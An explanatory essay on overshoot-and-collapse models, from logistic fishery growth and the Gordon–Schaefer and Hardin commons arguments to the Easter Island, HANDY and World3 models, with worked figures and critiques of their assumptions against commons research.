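# Overshoot-and-collapse models and how real societies manage shared resources

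## What collapse models and commons research each claim

Overshoot-and-collapse models are sets of equations in which a population or an industry grows by using a resource, keeps growing after the resource can no longer support it, and then falls steeply. Ecologists, economists and archaeologists have used them to explain the decline of past societies, and in 1972 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a large one to warn about the future of the world economy. Commons research is the study, mostly by political scientists, anthropologists and economists, of how groups share fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water. Its best-known result is that many groups made their own rules and kept the resource productive for centuries, though others ruined theirs.

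Collapse models and commons research can seem to contradict each other, in good part because they hold different things fixed. In the simple collapse models, people react to scarcity only in ways the modeller specified in advance, such as dying sooner or buying fewer boats. Commons researchers mostly study people who noticed the scarcity and changed the rules about who could take how much.

### Stocks, flows, feedback and delay in one fishery

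Most collapse models belong to system dynamics, a method that uses stocks, flows, feedbacks and delays to simulate change over time on a computer. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to it or draws it down. In a fishery, the fish are a stock, with breeding and growth as the inflow and the catch as the outflow. The boats are also a stock, with investment as the inflow and wear as the outflow.

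Feedback means that the size of a stock affects its own flows. Reinforcing loops produce exponential growth if nothing limits them. For example, more fish spawn more fish, and profits from fishing boats pay for more boats. Balancing loops counteract growth. Crowded fish run short of food, and when fish become scarce, each boat catches less, profits drop and owners stop investing. Delay is the time a response takes. A boat built in a good year may last twenty years, so the fleet can stay large long after the fish have gone.

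Ecologists usually describe the growth of the fish with the logistic equation:

G(S) = rS(1 − S/K)

Here S is the present stock and G(S) the amount it adds in a year. The regeneration rate r is the proportion by which the stock would grow each year when it is far below its maximum, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can sustain. (K here belongs to the fish. Some collapse models also have a carrying capacity for the human population, which is a separate quantity.) An online economics lecture, QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, uses r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 tonnes, which gives these figures:

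| Stock, S (tonnes) | Room left, 1 − S/K | Growth in a year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 45 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 125 |
| 600 | 0.4 | 120 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Growth peaks at half of K because it depends on the product of the number of fish there to breed and the room left for their young, and one falls as the other rises. Going from 500 tonnes to 600 raises the breeding stock by a fifth and cuts the room by a fifth, and 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96, so growth falls by 4 per cent. Going down to 400 swaps the two changes, so growth again falls by 4 per cent. The peak is always rK/4, here 125 tonnes, and fisheries scientists call it the maximum sustainable yield. Real stocks sometimes fit the curve fairly well. Radovich and MacCall (1979), in *A Management Model for the Central Stock of the Northern Anchovy*, fitted it to egg and larva surveys from 1951 to 1975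 and got a K of 4 million short tons, an r of 0.36 and a peak growth of 360,000 tons a year at a stock of 2 million.

The numbers r and K are parameters, but the choice of this curve is a structural assumption, and it matters more than it may seem to. *Maximum Sustainable Yield* (Tsikliras and Froese, 2019) describes a commonly used alternative, the Fox model, in which growth peaks at 37 per cent of K. It also reports the criticism that the logistic curve overstates how well depleted stocks recover. Under logistic growth, the smallest stocks grow fastest in proportion to their size, so a depleted stock always recovers once fishing stops. But real fish at very low density may fail to find mates, or another species may take their place in the food web.

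Even with logistic growth, a fishery can collapse if the catch doesn't fall when the stock does. Suppose managers fix the catch at 125 tonnes a year, the most the stock can replace, and a few cold years reduce the stock to 400 tonnes. Growth is now 120 tonnes, so the stock loses 5 tonnes in the first year and 15 in the tenth, and it is gone in the eighteenth. If the fleet instead takes a quarter of the stock each year, it still catches 125 tonnes when the stock is 500, but only 100 when the stock is 400. Growth then exceeds the catch, and the stock recovers. QuantEcon simulated both policies over a century of randomly good and bad years. Several of the fisheries with a fixed quota went to zero, while those with a proportional catch fluctuated around 500 tonnes.

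### Overshoot and collapse

In overshoot and collapse, population or output rises past what a resource can sustain, then falls steeply. *Generic Structures* (Breierova, 1997), a teaching paper from MIT, introduces the pattern with Goldfield, Arizona, a town that grew up after a gold strike in 1892. The district supported about 4,000 people for about five years, until the vein faulted, the ore got poorer and the miners left.

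Gold is non-renewable, so its stock has an outflow but no inflow. Donella Meadows, a system dynamics modeller and one of the MIT group of 1972, described such resources as stock-limited in her primer *Thinking in Systems* (2008). The whole stock is available from the start, and people can extract it as fast as their equipment allows, but the faster they extract it, the sooner it runs out. Extra reserves add little time when extraction grows exponentially. In her example, where the industry tries to grow by 5 per cent a year, doubling the resource delays the peak of extraction by only about fourteen years.

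Renewable resources are flow-limited. They can supply a harvest forever if it does not exceed regrowth, so a peak and crash are not inevitable. Meadows modeled a fishing industry in which boats last twenty years and owners aim for 5 per cent growth, and got three outcomes by changing only how well the boats catch scarce fish. With ordinary boats, the harvest overshoots slightly and levels off. Somewhat better technology, such as sonar, keeps catches per boat high for a little longer as the fish thin out, so the signal to stop investing comes late and the whole system oscillates. With better technology still, the fleet stays profitable at very low fish densities and wipes out nearly all the fish and then itself. The outcome depends on whether the balancing loop stops the fleet's growth before the stock falls too low to regenerate properly.

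In a synopsis of the thirty-year update of their book *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows give three general conditions for overshoot: rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in seeing the limit and responding to it. Without the delay, growth can slow in time. Breierova's deer model shows how much the outcome depends on the response. Her deer overshoot and crash even though the vegetation they eat regrows, partly because she gave them a constant birth rate, so hunger raises deaths but never lowers births. That assumption may be reasonable for deer over a few years, but using it for human beings over a few centuries needs evidence.

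### Why open access wastes a resource

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon drew on fieldwork to explain why people would keep adding boats to a fishery in trouble. In 1951 he surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island and found that lobster landings had not risen in years, while the numbers of traps and fishermen had gone up substantially. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he argued that what people called depletion or overexploitation was really a sign that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Rent is the surplus that a productive resource could earn over the cost of working it.

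The fishery above can show how the surplus disappears. Let each boat take 1 per cent of the stock a year and cost as much to run as 2 tonnes of fish will fetch. Once the stock has settled for a given size of fleet, the yearly figures, all in tonnes or their value, are:

| Boats | Stock | Total catch | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 21 | 580 | 121.8 | 42 | 79.8 |
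| 25 | 500 | 125 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The fishery earns its largest surplus with twenty boats. The owner of a twenty-first would still profit, catching 5.8 tonnes at a cost equal to 2 tonnes. But the other twenty boats would each catch 0.2 tonnes less, 4 tonnes in all, so the total catch would rise by only 1.8 tonnes, which is less than the added cost. The newcomer has no reason to count the other boats' losses, and neither does anyone who follows, so boats keep arriving until there are forty. By then no boat earns more than its costs, and the total catch is a third lower than it was with twenty.

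These figures use the version of the model that economists call Gordon–Schaefer. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, found from the archives that Gordon's 1954 equations included neither time nor logistic growth, and that the biologist Milner Schaefer added the growth curve three years later. In Gordon's original, extra boats always raise the total catch a little, so the only waste is of money and labour.

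The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined herdsmen on a shared pasture, each asking what he gains by adding one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. With ten herdsmen and equal shares, he bears a tenth. Every herdsman reaches the same answer, and the pasture is ruined. Hardin's main subject was human population growth, and his remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He took the pasture example from William Forster Lloyd, who had lectured on it at Oxford in the 1830s. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin did not mention Gordon.

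Hardin's conclusion is much stronger than Gordon's. The forty boats are a poor use of labour, but the 200 tonnes of fish remain, because below that level a boat cannot cover its cost. Open access leads to ruin only with a further condition: very cheap fishing, a price that climbs as fish get scarce, a threshold in the biology, or a fleet that is slow to shrink. Hardin also assumed that herdsmen are strictly self-interested, as the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) notes, and that they never talk to each other about the grass.

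### Open access, common property and Hardin's concession

A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users and where what one user takes is lost to the others. Fish, groundwater and grazing land usually qualify. The term doesn't specify the rules for using the resource. Under open access, anyone may use it, and nobody limits how much anyone takes. Under common property, a defined group owns or controls it, excludes outsiders and makes rules for its members. The state or a private owner may hold it instead.

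Beaver around James Bay in Quebec came under two of these arrangements within a generation. Indigenous hunting groups had long regulated trapping by custom. In the 1920s railways and high fur prices brought in outside trappers, the local groups lost control of their territories, and both sides overtrapped the beaver. After 1930 the law barred outsiders and later recognised the family territories, and the beaver recovered with no change in their biology.

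Gordon blurred the distinction between common property and open access. In 1953 he argued that overfishing occurs because most fishing grounds are "the common property of all who may wish to use them", which is a definition of open access. Generations of students then learned that common property leads to ruin, although the argument doesn't apply to a village that limits each household to a set number of cows.

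Hardin later accepted part of this. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) wrote that, to judge from his critics, the weightiest mistake in the original essay was omitting the adjective "unmanaged", and that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. He conceded less than people often suggest. He still held that with an unmanaged commons "ruin is inevitable", to which the forty boats are a counterexample. He also described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, so a self-governing group of users still had no obvious place in his scheme. Karpoff (2021) makes a deeper objection, that Hardin traced the problem to free will in a world of limits and therefore proposed coercion, whereas Gordon and other earlier economists had written about property rights.

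Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, is the person most associated with the idea that users can manage a shared resource themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she argued that people who depend on a common-pool resource can often do this without selling it off or handing it to the state. They do it by building institutions, meaning sets of rules, written or not, that people actually follow and enforce. She studied cases that had lasted for centuries and others that had failed, and identified eight features of the lasting ones, which she called design principles. She objected to the assumption that users are trapped in overuse, and to policies based on it, but she did not claim that users always succeed or that governments and markets always fail.

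### Three uses of a model

How much any of these models proves depends on what it is used for. The most modest use is to show that something could happen. Breierova chose the constants in her general model arbitrarily and said that they have no meaning, which is fine for this purpose. The modeller still has to show that the equations produce the result, that the assumptions are not absurd, and that the result survives reasonable changes to them. Hardin's herdsman is a model of this kind. It shows how sensible people could ruin a pasture, but Hardin wrongly presents that outcome as inevitable.

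Explaining a past population decline with an overshoot-and-collapse model requires independent evidence that the resource ran down, that it did so before the population fell, that nobody was effectively limiting its use, and that drought, disease or war does not explain the fall as well or better. A good fit between the model's curve and the population's rise and fall is weak evidence, because Breierova uses the same few equations for oil wells, deer and, in an exercise for students, the Maya.

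Forecasting is the hardest claim to support, because the parameters must come from measurements made beforehand and the forecasts must succeed on data not used to fit the model. Until then, each run is a scenario that is informative about the future only if its assumptions hold, including the assumption that people do not change their rules. Gordon hoped his model would guide fisheries policy, but in a July 1954 letter quoted by Parent and colleagues, he admitted that it looked "pretty impractical". He had no estimates of the natural size of a fish population or of how far a given catch would reduce it. Schaefer's version still has this difficulty. According to Tsikliras and Froese, managers cannot determine a stock's maximum sustainable yield until fishing has gone well past it.

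## Two small models that produce collapse

Schaefer's fishery model tracks fish and boats. Replacing the boats with people, whose numbers grow when food is plentiful and shrink when it is scarce, turns it into a small model of a society. In *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, Brander and Taylor (1998) applied this idea to the Polynesian island, which lies more than 3,000 km off the coast of Chile. Based on the archaeology of the time, they assumed that a small party settled the island around the year 400, that their descendants cleared its palm forest and reached about 10,000 people around 1400, and that only about 3,000 remained when Dutch ships arrived in 1722. Archaeologists have since disputed that decline, but the model is still worth studying because its equations are among the simplest that can make a society overshoot.

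### Easter Island in two equations

The model has two stocks, the resource S and the human population L:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two stocks change per decade. S is the island's forest and soil together. The first term in its equation is the logistic growth curve from the fishery, with r as the regeneration rate and K as the carrying capacity of the resource. The second term is the harvest. Someone who did nothing but harvest for a decade would bring in αS, so α measures how productive harvesters are. Because this amount depends on S, a thinner forest yields less for the same work. β is the share of working time that people spend harvesting, and the rest goes into making tools, houses and statues.

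In the population equation, b and d are the birth and death rates of people with nothing to harvest. Because d is greater than b, the population would die out without the resource. Each person's harvest is αβS, and φ converts it into extra population growth, through more births or fewer deaths.

β never changes, because Brander and Taylor assumed that the islanders always spend the same fraction of their income on food. If the stock halves, food takes twice as much work to get, so everyone eats half as much and spends just as long harvesting as before. Access to the forest is open, so the price of food covers the harvester's labour and nothing else.

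| Symbol | Value | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| K | 12,000 units | Keeps S and L similar in size |
| r | 0.04 a decade | The island's palm took 40 to 60 years to fruit |
| α | 0.00001 | With a full forest, a household can feed itself in about a fifth of its working time |
| β | 0.4 | Harvesting probably took somewhat less than half of all labour |
| b − d | −0.1 a decade | A population without the resource shrinks by a tenth each decade |
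| φ | 4 | Population grows only while S is above roughly half of K |
| L at the start | 40 people | A common estimate of the founding party |

At the steady state, neither the population nor the resource changes. Population is constant when φαβS = d − b. Since φαβ is 0.000016 and d − b is 0.1, S must be 6,250. The resource is constant when regrowth equals the harvest, so rS(1 − S/K) = αβLS. Cancelling S and rearranging gives L = (r/αβ)(1 − S/K), which is 10,000 × (1 − 6,250/12,000), or about 4,790 people. Each of them harvests 0.025 units a decade. The forest and soil can regrow by at most rK/4, or 120 units a decade, so the human carrying capacity at that harvest rate is 4,800, almost exactly the steady-state population.

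The population first overshoots it. When the 40 settlers land, the stock is full and each of them harvests 0.048 units a decade, nearly twice what they need to keep their numbers steady. The population therefore grows by about 9 per cent a decade and doubles every 75 years. For the first 300 years it barely depletes the resource. After about 900 years it reaches roughly 10,000, twice what the island can feed.

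The population must peak just as the stock falls through 6,250, because population growth stops at that level. The 10,000 people are then harvesting 250 units a decade while only 120 grow back, so the stock keeps falling. It reaches its low point about 250 years later, near 1500. In 1722, the year the Dutch arrived, the simulated population is about 3,800 and still declining. Anderies and Bozicevic, of Arizona State University, have put the equations and these values online as runnable code.

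### Slow palms and fast palms

Brander and Taylor wanted to explain why other large Polynesian islands, whose settlers also cleared forest, had no such crash. The common palms there fruit in seven to ten years, so Brander and Taylor raised r from 0.04 to 0.35 and changed nothing else. The model's population then peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, a drop of less than 1 per cent.

The reason is the difference between how fast the population and the forest can grow. The population can double in 75 years. With r at 0.04, a badly depleted forest needs about 170 years to double even if nobody cuts it, so the population far overshoots what the forest can support before scarcity limits it. With r at 0.35, the forest needs about 20 years, and the stock quickly settles to whatever level the current population allows. The overshoot disappears only when r is above 0.71, but Brander and Taylor note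 that at 0.15 or 0.2 the crash would be too small for archaeologists to detect.

The crash therefore depends on one parameter, which is among the least certain. Brander and Taylor call their conversion of fruiting times into values of r "plausible but very rough". Trees keep growing long after they first bear fruit, and the resource in the model includes soil as well as palms. Nobody measured the regeneration rate of the two together.

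The steady-state stock of 6,250 units doesn't depend on r or K, so an island with a higher r or K supports more people at the same standard of living. Better tools can reduce both the stock and the population. If α doubles, the steady stock falls to 3,125 units and the steady population to about 3,700.

Brander and Taylor also applied the model to twelve smaller islands that Polynesians had settled but that were empty when Europeans arrived. If K is below 6,250, no steady population exists, because even the untouched stock is too small for births to keep up with deaths. A colony there would shrink from its first decade, which differs somewhat from their suggestion that settlers would eventually have run the resource down and died out.

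### HANDY adds a store of wealth and an elite

The crash in Brander and Taylor's main run is really a large swing on the way to a steady state. People never die out, and the resource recovers. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, pointed this out and set out to model something more drastic. They added two features that they thought Brander and Taylor had wrongly left out, a store of accumulated wealth and a division into commoners and elites. In slightly simplified notation, their four equations are:

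Commoners: dC/dt = (b − m)C

Elites: dE/dt = (b′ − m′)E

Nature: dy/dt = γy(λ − y) − δCy

Wealth: dw/dt = δCy − fs(C + κE)

Time is now in years. C and E are the numbers of commoners and elites, b and b′ their birth rates, and m and m′ their death rates. Nature, y, has a carrying capacity λ of 100 units, which Motesharrei and colleagues call eco-dollars. With γ at 0.01, a depleted nature regrows at a rate of γλ, or 100 per cent a year, 250 times as fast as Brander and Taylor's forest. Only commoners work, and the depletion factor δ is the fraction of nature that each of them turns into wealth in a year. Commoners receive a subsistence salary s of 0.0005 eco-dollars a year, and elites receive κ times as much, where κ is the inequality factor.

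The remaining symbol, f, is the fraction of full pay that people get. It depends on a famine threshold, which is a store of wealth equal to ten years' full pay for everyone, with elites counted at their higher rate. While wealth is above the threshold, f is 1 and the death rate is 1 per cent a year. Below it, f falls in proportion to the store, and the death rate of commoners rises towards 7 per cent a year as the store empties. Elites take the same proportional cut but from a much higher level, so with κ at 100 their death rate does not rise until the store has fallen to a hundredth of the threshold. The birth rate is 3 per cent a year for both classes, regardless of how much people eat.

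Without elites, the best depletion factor, δ, is the one that sustains the most people. The population holds steady when deaths match births at 3 per cent, which happens when f is two-thirds. Each commoner then consumes two-thirds of 0.0005, or 0.000333 eco-dollars a year, and must produce the same amount, so δy = 0.000333. Nature regrows fastest at half its carrying capacity, y = 50, so the best δ is 0.000333/50 = 6.67 × 10⁻⁶. Regrowth is then 25 eco-dollars a year, which supports 75,000 people.

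Motesharrei and colleagues started each run with 100 commoners and an untouched nature, and raised δ from one run to the next. The human carrying capacities below are calculated from their formula.

| Depletion factor | Multiple of the optimum | Human carrying capacity | What the run does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.67 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 75,000 | Population levels off smoothly |
| 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 48,000 | Population overshoots, oscillates and settles |
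| 2.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 32,800 | Boom, collapse and revival, repeated indefinitely |
| 3.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 | 24,800 | People, nature and wealth all fall to zero |

More productive workers deplete nature faster and fill the store sooner. The store keeps feeding a growing population after nature has declined, and this delay causes the collapse. Brander and Taylor's model crashes only if the forest regrows slowly, whereas HANDY can crash even when nature regrows very quickly.

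Collapse depends on the total depletion of nature, not on how much each worker depletes. In other runs, Motesharrei and colleagues added non-workers who receive the same pay as workers. With one non-worker to every four workers, a depletion rate per worker (δ) of 4.33 × 10⁻⁵ ends in total collapse. With six non-workers to every worker, the same δ leads to a steady state, because depletion averages about 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ per person. They interpret having more non-workers as equivalent to a shorter working week.

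Even in the "soft landing" at the optimum, commoners live permanently on two-thirds of subsistence pay. The birth rate in HANDY never falls, so the population can stop growing only if a food shortage raises the death rate to match it. That death rate is 3 per cent a year, which in a stable population means an average life of about 33 years.

Although the last run ends in total collapse, nature can never reach zero in HANDY's equations, because regrowth and depletion are both proportional to what remains. The published runs used one-year steps and low-precision numbers, which can turn a tiny remnant into zero. *Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two* (Karpovich, 2023) reproduced every scenario with shorter steps and higher precision, and found that in some edge cases a nearly infinitesimal amount of nature survives and eventually regrows, though not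 within the 500 to 1,000 years that the runs cover. This qualifies Motesharrei and colleagues' claim that irreversible collapse is an advantage of HANDY over similar models, which produce it only with an explicit minimum stock. Real forests do die out for good, but HANDY doesn't model the biology that makes this happen.

### What a few elites do

The run that attracted the most attention starts from the optimal depletion factor, at which a society of only commoners settles without collapsing. Motesharrei and colleagues added elites with an inequality factor of 100, beginning with only 0.001 of an elite person. For about 500 years the result looks the same as it did without elites. Then the elites become numerous enough to drain the store, the commoners starve, and the elites die after them. Nature recovers fully, but no people remain. Motesharrei and colleagues call this a Type-L collapse,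 for the loss of labour, as opposed to a Type-N collapse, in which nature is exhausted.

The timing follows from the birth and death rates. The commoner population stops growing once it reaches the carrying capacity, but the elites still have enough to eat, so their population keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. At that rate, an elite population of 0.001 grows to 750 in about 680 years. Those 750 people would claim as much as 75,000 commoners do.

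Motesharrei and colleagues conclude that collapse is "difficult to avoid" in an unequal society. With equal birth rates, their equations make it unavoidable. The elite death rate is never higher than the commoners' and is lower whenever food runs short, so the ratio of elites to commoners can only rise. To get a steady state with κ at 10, they had to set birth rates at 6.5 per cent a year for commoners and 2 per cent for elites. In this run, which they label a soft landing for an unequal society, commoners receive a twelfth of subsistence pay and live for about 15 years on average.

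So the collapse depends on two structural assumptions, that the elites' pay never falls relative to the commoners' and that no elite ever becomes a commoner. In *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (2019), Akhavan and Yorke looked for conditions under which HANDY's population must die out. They also found that letting some elites drop into the commoner class sometimes prevents the collapse.

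### What stays fixed during a run

In both models, scarcity makes people eat less and die sooner. Most other things a society might change stay constant throughout.

| Held fixed | Brander and Taylor | HANDY |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting effort | 40 per cent of all labour | Each commoner takes the fraction δ of nature every year |
| Division of output | Everyone gets the same | Elites get κ times a commoner's pay |
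| Access rules | Open access | No limit on how much commoners take |
| Birth response | Growth rises in proportion to food per person | Births constant, only deaths respond |
| Isolation | No trade and no migration | No trade, and nobody arrives |
| Technique | No progress | Gains in efficiency and growth in use cancel out |

Some of these assumptions suit some places, such as Easter Island, which was about as isolated as a society can be. Brander and Taylor suggest that their model might also fit the Maya, but by their own account people left the Maya lowlands as harvests failed, and the equations can represent leaving only as deaths. HANDY's death rate is meant to cover emigration as well as famine and violence, but a society that loses people to its neighbours is in a very different position from one that starves.

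The birth response is doubtful even for poor farming societies. Brander and Taylor note that Malthus, whose theory of population they use, thought that later marriage was the main check on population in western Europe and that famine was nature's last resort. They defend their own version by arguing that marriage customs and infanticide also reduce growth when food is short. Their φ can represent these effects, but HANDY's constant birth rate cannot. For rich modern countries, where fertility falls as income rises, Brander and Taylor expect that a realistic birth response would probably let a society escape the cycles.

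That leaves effort and access, which the users of a shared resource can most directly change. In the model, islanders whose harvests have halved never agree with their neighbours to leave a stand of palms alone. Brander and Taylor anticipated this objection and argued that conditions on Easter Island made such rules unlikely, but their equations include no rules, so their simulation can't test that claim.

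### Tainter's objections

HANDY became news before the journal published it, after a blog post on the *Guardian*'s website. *Discover* magazine then asked Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist at Utah State University, for his opinion. The HANDY paper repeatedly cites his book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. Tainter called the paper "trivial and deeply flawed", and *Discover* printed his reasons in full in *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*.

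His first complaint was that the paper never defines collapse and that its historical examples mix different processes. The examples support this criticism. Everyone dies in HANDY's worst runs, but the paper's introduction lists the fall of the Zhou, Han, Tang and Song dynasties, the decline of two Mexican cities to between a fifth and a quarter of their peak populations, and Neolithic regions in Europe that lost 30 to 60 per cent of their population. Some of these were political breakdowns in a country that survived. The Oxford anthropologist Steve Rayner made a similar point to *Discover*, noting that Chinese civilisation is about 4,000 years old.

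Tainter also said that there is no evidence that elite consumption caused ancient societies to collapse. Motesharrei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by citing historians who gave class divisions a central part in particular collapses. But they reject droughts, earthquakes and invasions as general explanations because societies had often survived them before. By the same reasoning, inequality is not a general explanation either, since nearly every large state of the past had a rich elite while it flourished. To show that elites caused a collapse, one would need evidence that their share grew beforehand and that commoners went hungry as a result, and HANDY contains no such data.

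He also objected that the assumption of two classes in modern society rests on two papers in physics journals, and that modellers can easily program the outcome they want once they have set their assumptions. The second objection is partly fair. Any model's outcome follows from its assumptions, and Motesharrei and colleagues publish every equation. But a reader who sees only the graphs would not guess that, with equal birth rates, any unequal society in HANDY is bound to die out.

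Motesharrei and colleagues describe HANDY as a framework for "thought experiments" that is not intended to describe individual cases. Used that way, the model succeeds in showing that unequal consumption could in principle ruin a society that had not exhausted its resources. But they go beyond that use in the same paper when they offer the Maya as an example of a Type-L collapse and Easter Island as an example of a Type-N collapse, and when they introduce the unequal runs as those "most closely reflecting the reality of our world today".

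They acknowledged that holding κ constant is a limitation. In later versions they planned to add an inequality factor that responds to the rest of the model; policies that change depletion, inequality and birth rates; separate kinds of natural resource; and several regions that trade and fight. Motesharrei (2014), in *Minimal Models of Human-Nature Interaction*, had already included policies in a separate model of the water supply around Phoenix, Arizona, in which people move into the region when water is plentiful and leave when it is short.

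### Later versions of HANDY

Several groups have since extended HANDY, mostly by changing what happens to nature. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, dropped the two classes, as in their earlier work, and added a stock of non-renewable resources. They also made the harvest level off as people crowd onto the resource, whereas in the original model the harvest from a given stock grows in proportion to the population without limit. In their version, the population can hold steady only after it has used up all the non-renewable resources and lives on what regrows. A growing population can also damage nature's capacity to regenerate. If the damage is permanent, the population always collapses, but if nature can recover, even after a delay, the population may survive, and late cuts in extraction and consumption often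 prevent extinction.

Patry and colleagues, in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024), added random shocks to the version without elites. Small shocks did not change whether a society collapsed or reached a steady state. This result bears on the isolation assumption, but only for small shocks.

Savitsky, Burnett and Beckage (2025) added climate to the model in *Carbon, Climate, and Collapse*, published in *Systems*. The simulated society emits carbon in proportion to its accumulated wealth. The carbon warms the planet, and warming reduces both the carrying capacity of nature and the amount of carbon that vegetation absorbs. They set κ to 1, so inequality plays no part, and ran the model for 1,000 years from 1850 under 648 combinations of four parameters. The society lasted only in runs with zero emissions. In every other run, the population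 peaked around 2100 and then fell below one person between 2394 and 2850.

Ecosystems that tolerated more warming ended up with more of it, because the society lived longer and emitted more. But the uniform result also depends on keeping the carbon emitted per unit of wealth constant for a millennium in each run. Savitsky and colleagues list new technology, policy and people's reactions to climate change among the things they left out. They argue that falling emissions would only postpone the collapse unless emissions reached net zero. The finding is therefore mostly a restatement of why emissions need to reach net zero, and the dates are of little use for predicting when anything would happen.

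HANDY2, which Karpovich developed with the three researchers who created HANDY, is much larger than the original and is fitted to real data on population and energy use. It covers the world from 1700 to 2200, with separate stocks of biomass and fossil fuel, a flow of renewable energy, investment, and movement between the classes. In the baseline run, the population peaks at 10.5 billion and falls to 4.5 billion by 2200 as fossil fuels run down. Cutting the inequality factor from 100 to 10 only softens the decline. If the ceiling on renewable energy also rises, the population stays near its peak instead of collapsing.

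That ceiling largely decides the outcome. In the baseline, renewables can never supply more than 80 exajoules a year, while fossil fuels now supply about 200 exajoules of usable energy. In the runs that avoid collapse, the ceiling rises to 360 by 2200. Karpovich admits that the figure is somewhat speculative, and quotes an estimate that ground-based wind turbines alone could reach 2,450 exajoules a year. Small changes to the baseline parameters also make the collapse mild in some variants and severe in others.

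HANDY2 implements part of the 2014 plan. Birth rates, inequality and the renewable ceiling can now change during a run, and elites can become commoners. But the modeller sets most of these changes by date, so inequality falls around 2100 whether or not people in the model are hungry. One policy does respond to conditions in the model. From 1990, a subsidy shifts investment from fossil fuels to renewables, and it grows as long as fossil fuels employ more than twice as many workers as renewables.

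## The Limits to Growth model and its checks against data

In 1972 the MIT group based their book *The Limits to Growth*, which sold about 10 million copies, on a large model called World3. As in HANDY2, policies in World3 change on dates that the modeller sets. Researchers have been comparing World3's runs with real data since at least 2008.

### How World3 works

World3 grew out of the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who moved from control systems to management and founded system dynamics. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012) recounts that Forrester went to a meeting of the Club of Rome in 1970 and sketched a model of the world on the flight home. The Club, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists worried about the effects of growth, offered to sponsor the work. Forrester preferred to continue on his own and published his model, World2, in 1971. His former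 student Dennis Meadows assembled the team that built World3 for the Club.

The model treats the world as one region with five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. It combines all ores and fuels into one stock, which can only shrink, and all long-lived pollutants into another. Growth comes from two reinforcing loops, in which more people have more children and more factories build more factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery counteract this growth.

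As the resource stock falls, the remaining deposits are poorer and harder to reach, so industry has to put a larger share of its capital into getting them. That capital makes no goods. World3 gives industrial capital a life of 14 years and needs three units of it for each unit of yearly output. Suppose that industry has 1,400 units, of which 100 wear out each year, and that it reinvests 35 per cent of its output:

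| Share of capital used to get resources | Output in a year | New capital | Net change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 420 | 147 | +47 |
| 40% | 280 | 98 | −2 |
| 70% | 140 | 49 | −51 |

Industry grows by about 3 per cent a year in the first row, stands almost still in the second and shrinks by nearly 4 per cent a year in the third. It shrinks because investment no longer covers wear, even though nothing has run out. In the full model the decline spreads to farms, which need fertiliser, and to hospitals, which need equipment. As food becomes scarce, more industrial output goes to agriculture, which leaves even less for new factories. Population keeps rising for a while, since many young people have yet to have children, and then falls as hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

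### The standard run and the stabilised world

The best-known run covers 1900 to 2100 and assumes no major change in how the world economy has worked. The group called it the standard run, and later writers call it business as usual. In 1970 about 95 per cent of the 1900 stock of resources is still in the ground, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use but only about 60 years if use grows by 4 per cent a year. Industry peaks and collapses in the first half of the twenty-first century, and population follows.

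The group then removed the obstacles one by one, and each time growth ran into another. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Scarce resources |
| Twice as many resources | Pollution |
| New resources needed per unit of output cut to a quarter from 1975 | Pollution |
| Pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter from 1975 | Shortage of farmland, then of food |
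| Crop yields doubled from 1975 | Pollution, because total output is now so large |

To get a stable world, the group also had to stop the two reinforcing loops. In the first stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975 and investment equals wear from 1990. People also recycle, pollute less, restore soils, build machines to last and spend more on services and food. The population settles slightly above its level in the early 1970s, with an average income about three times the world average at that time. A looser version, in which couples have perfect birth control and want two children, also stabilises, but with more people and lower incomes. When the group started these looser policies in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resources ran short before 2100.

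World3 represents a policy by switching between two values of a constant, or two versions of a curve, in a "policy year" that the modeller picks. People in the model respond to some things without a switch. Birth rates fall about a generation after incomes rise, and capital moves into farming when food is short. But scarcity never leads anyone to limit extraction. The run that sets births equal to deaths therefore doesn't show whether people would agree to such a rule or how they would enforce it, and the group described it as an experimental device, not a recommendation.

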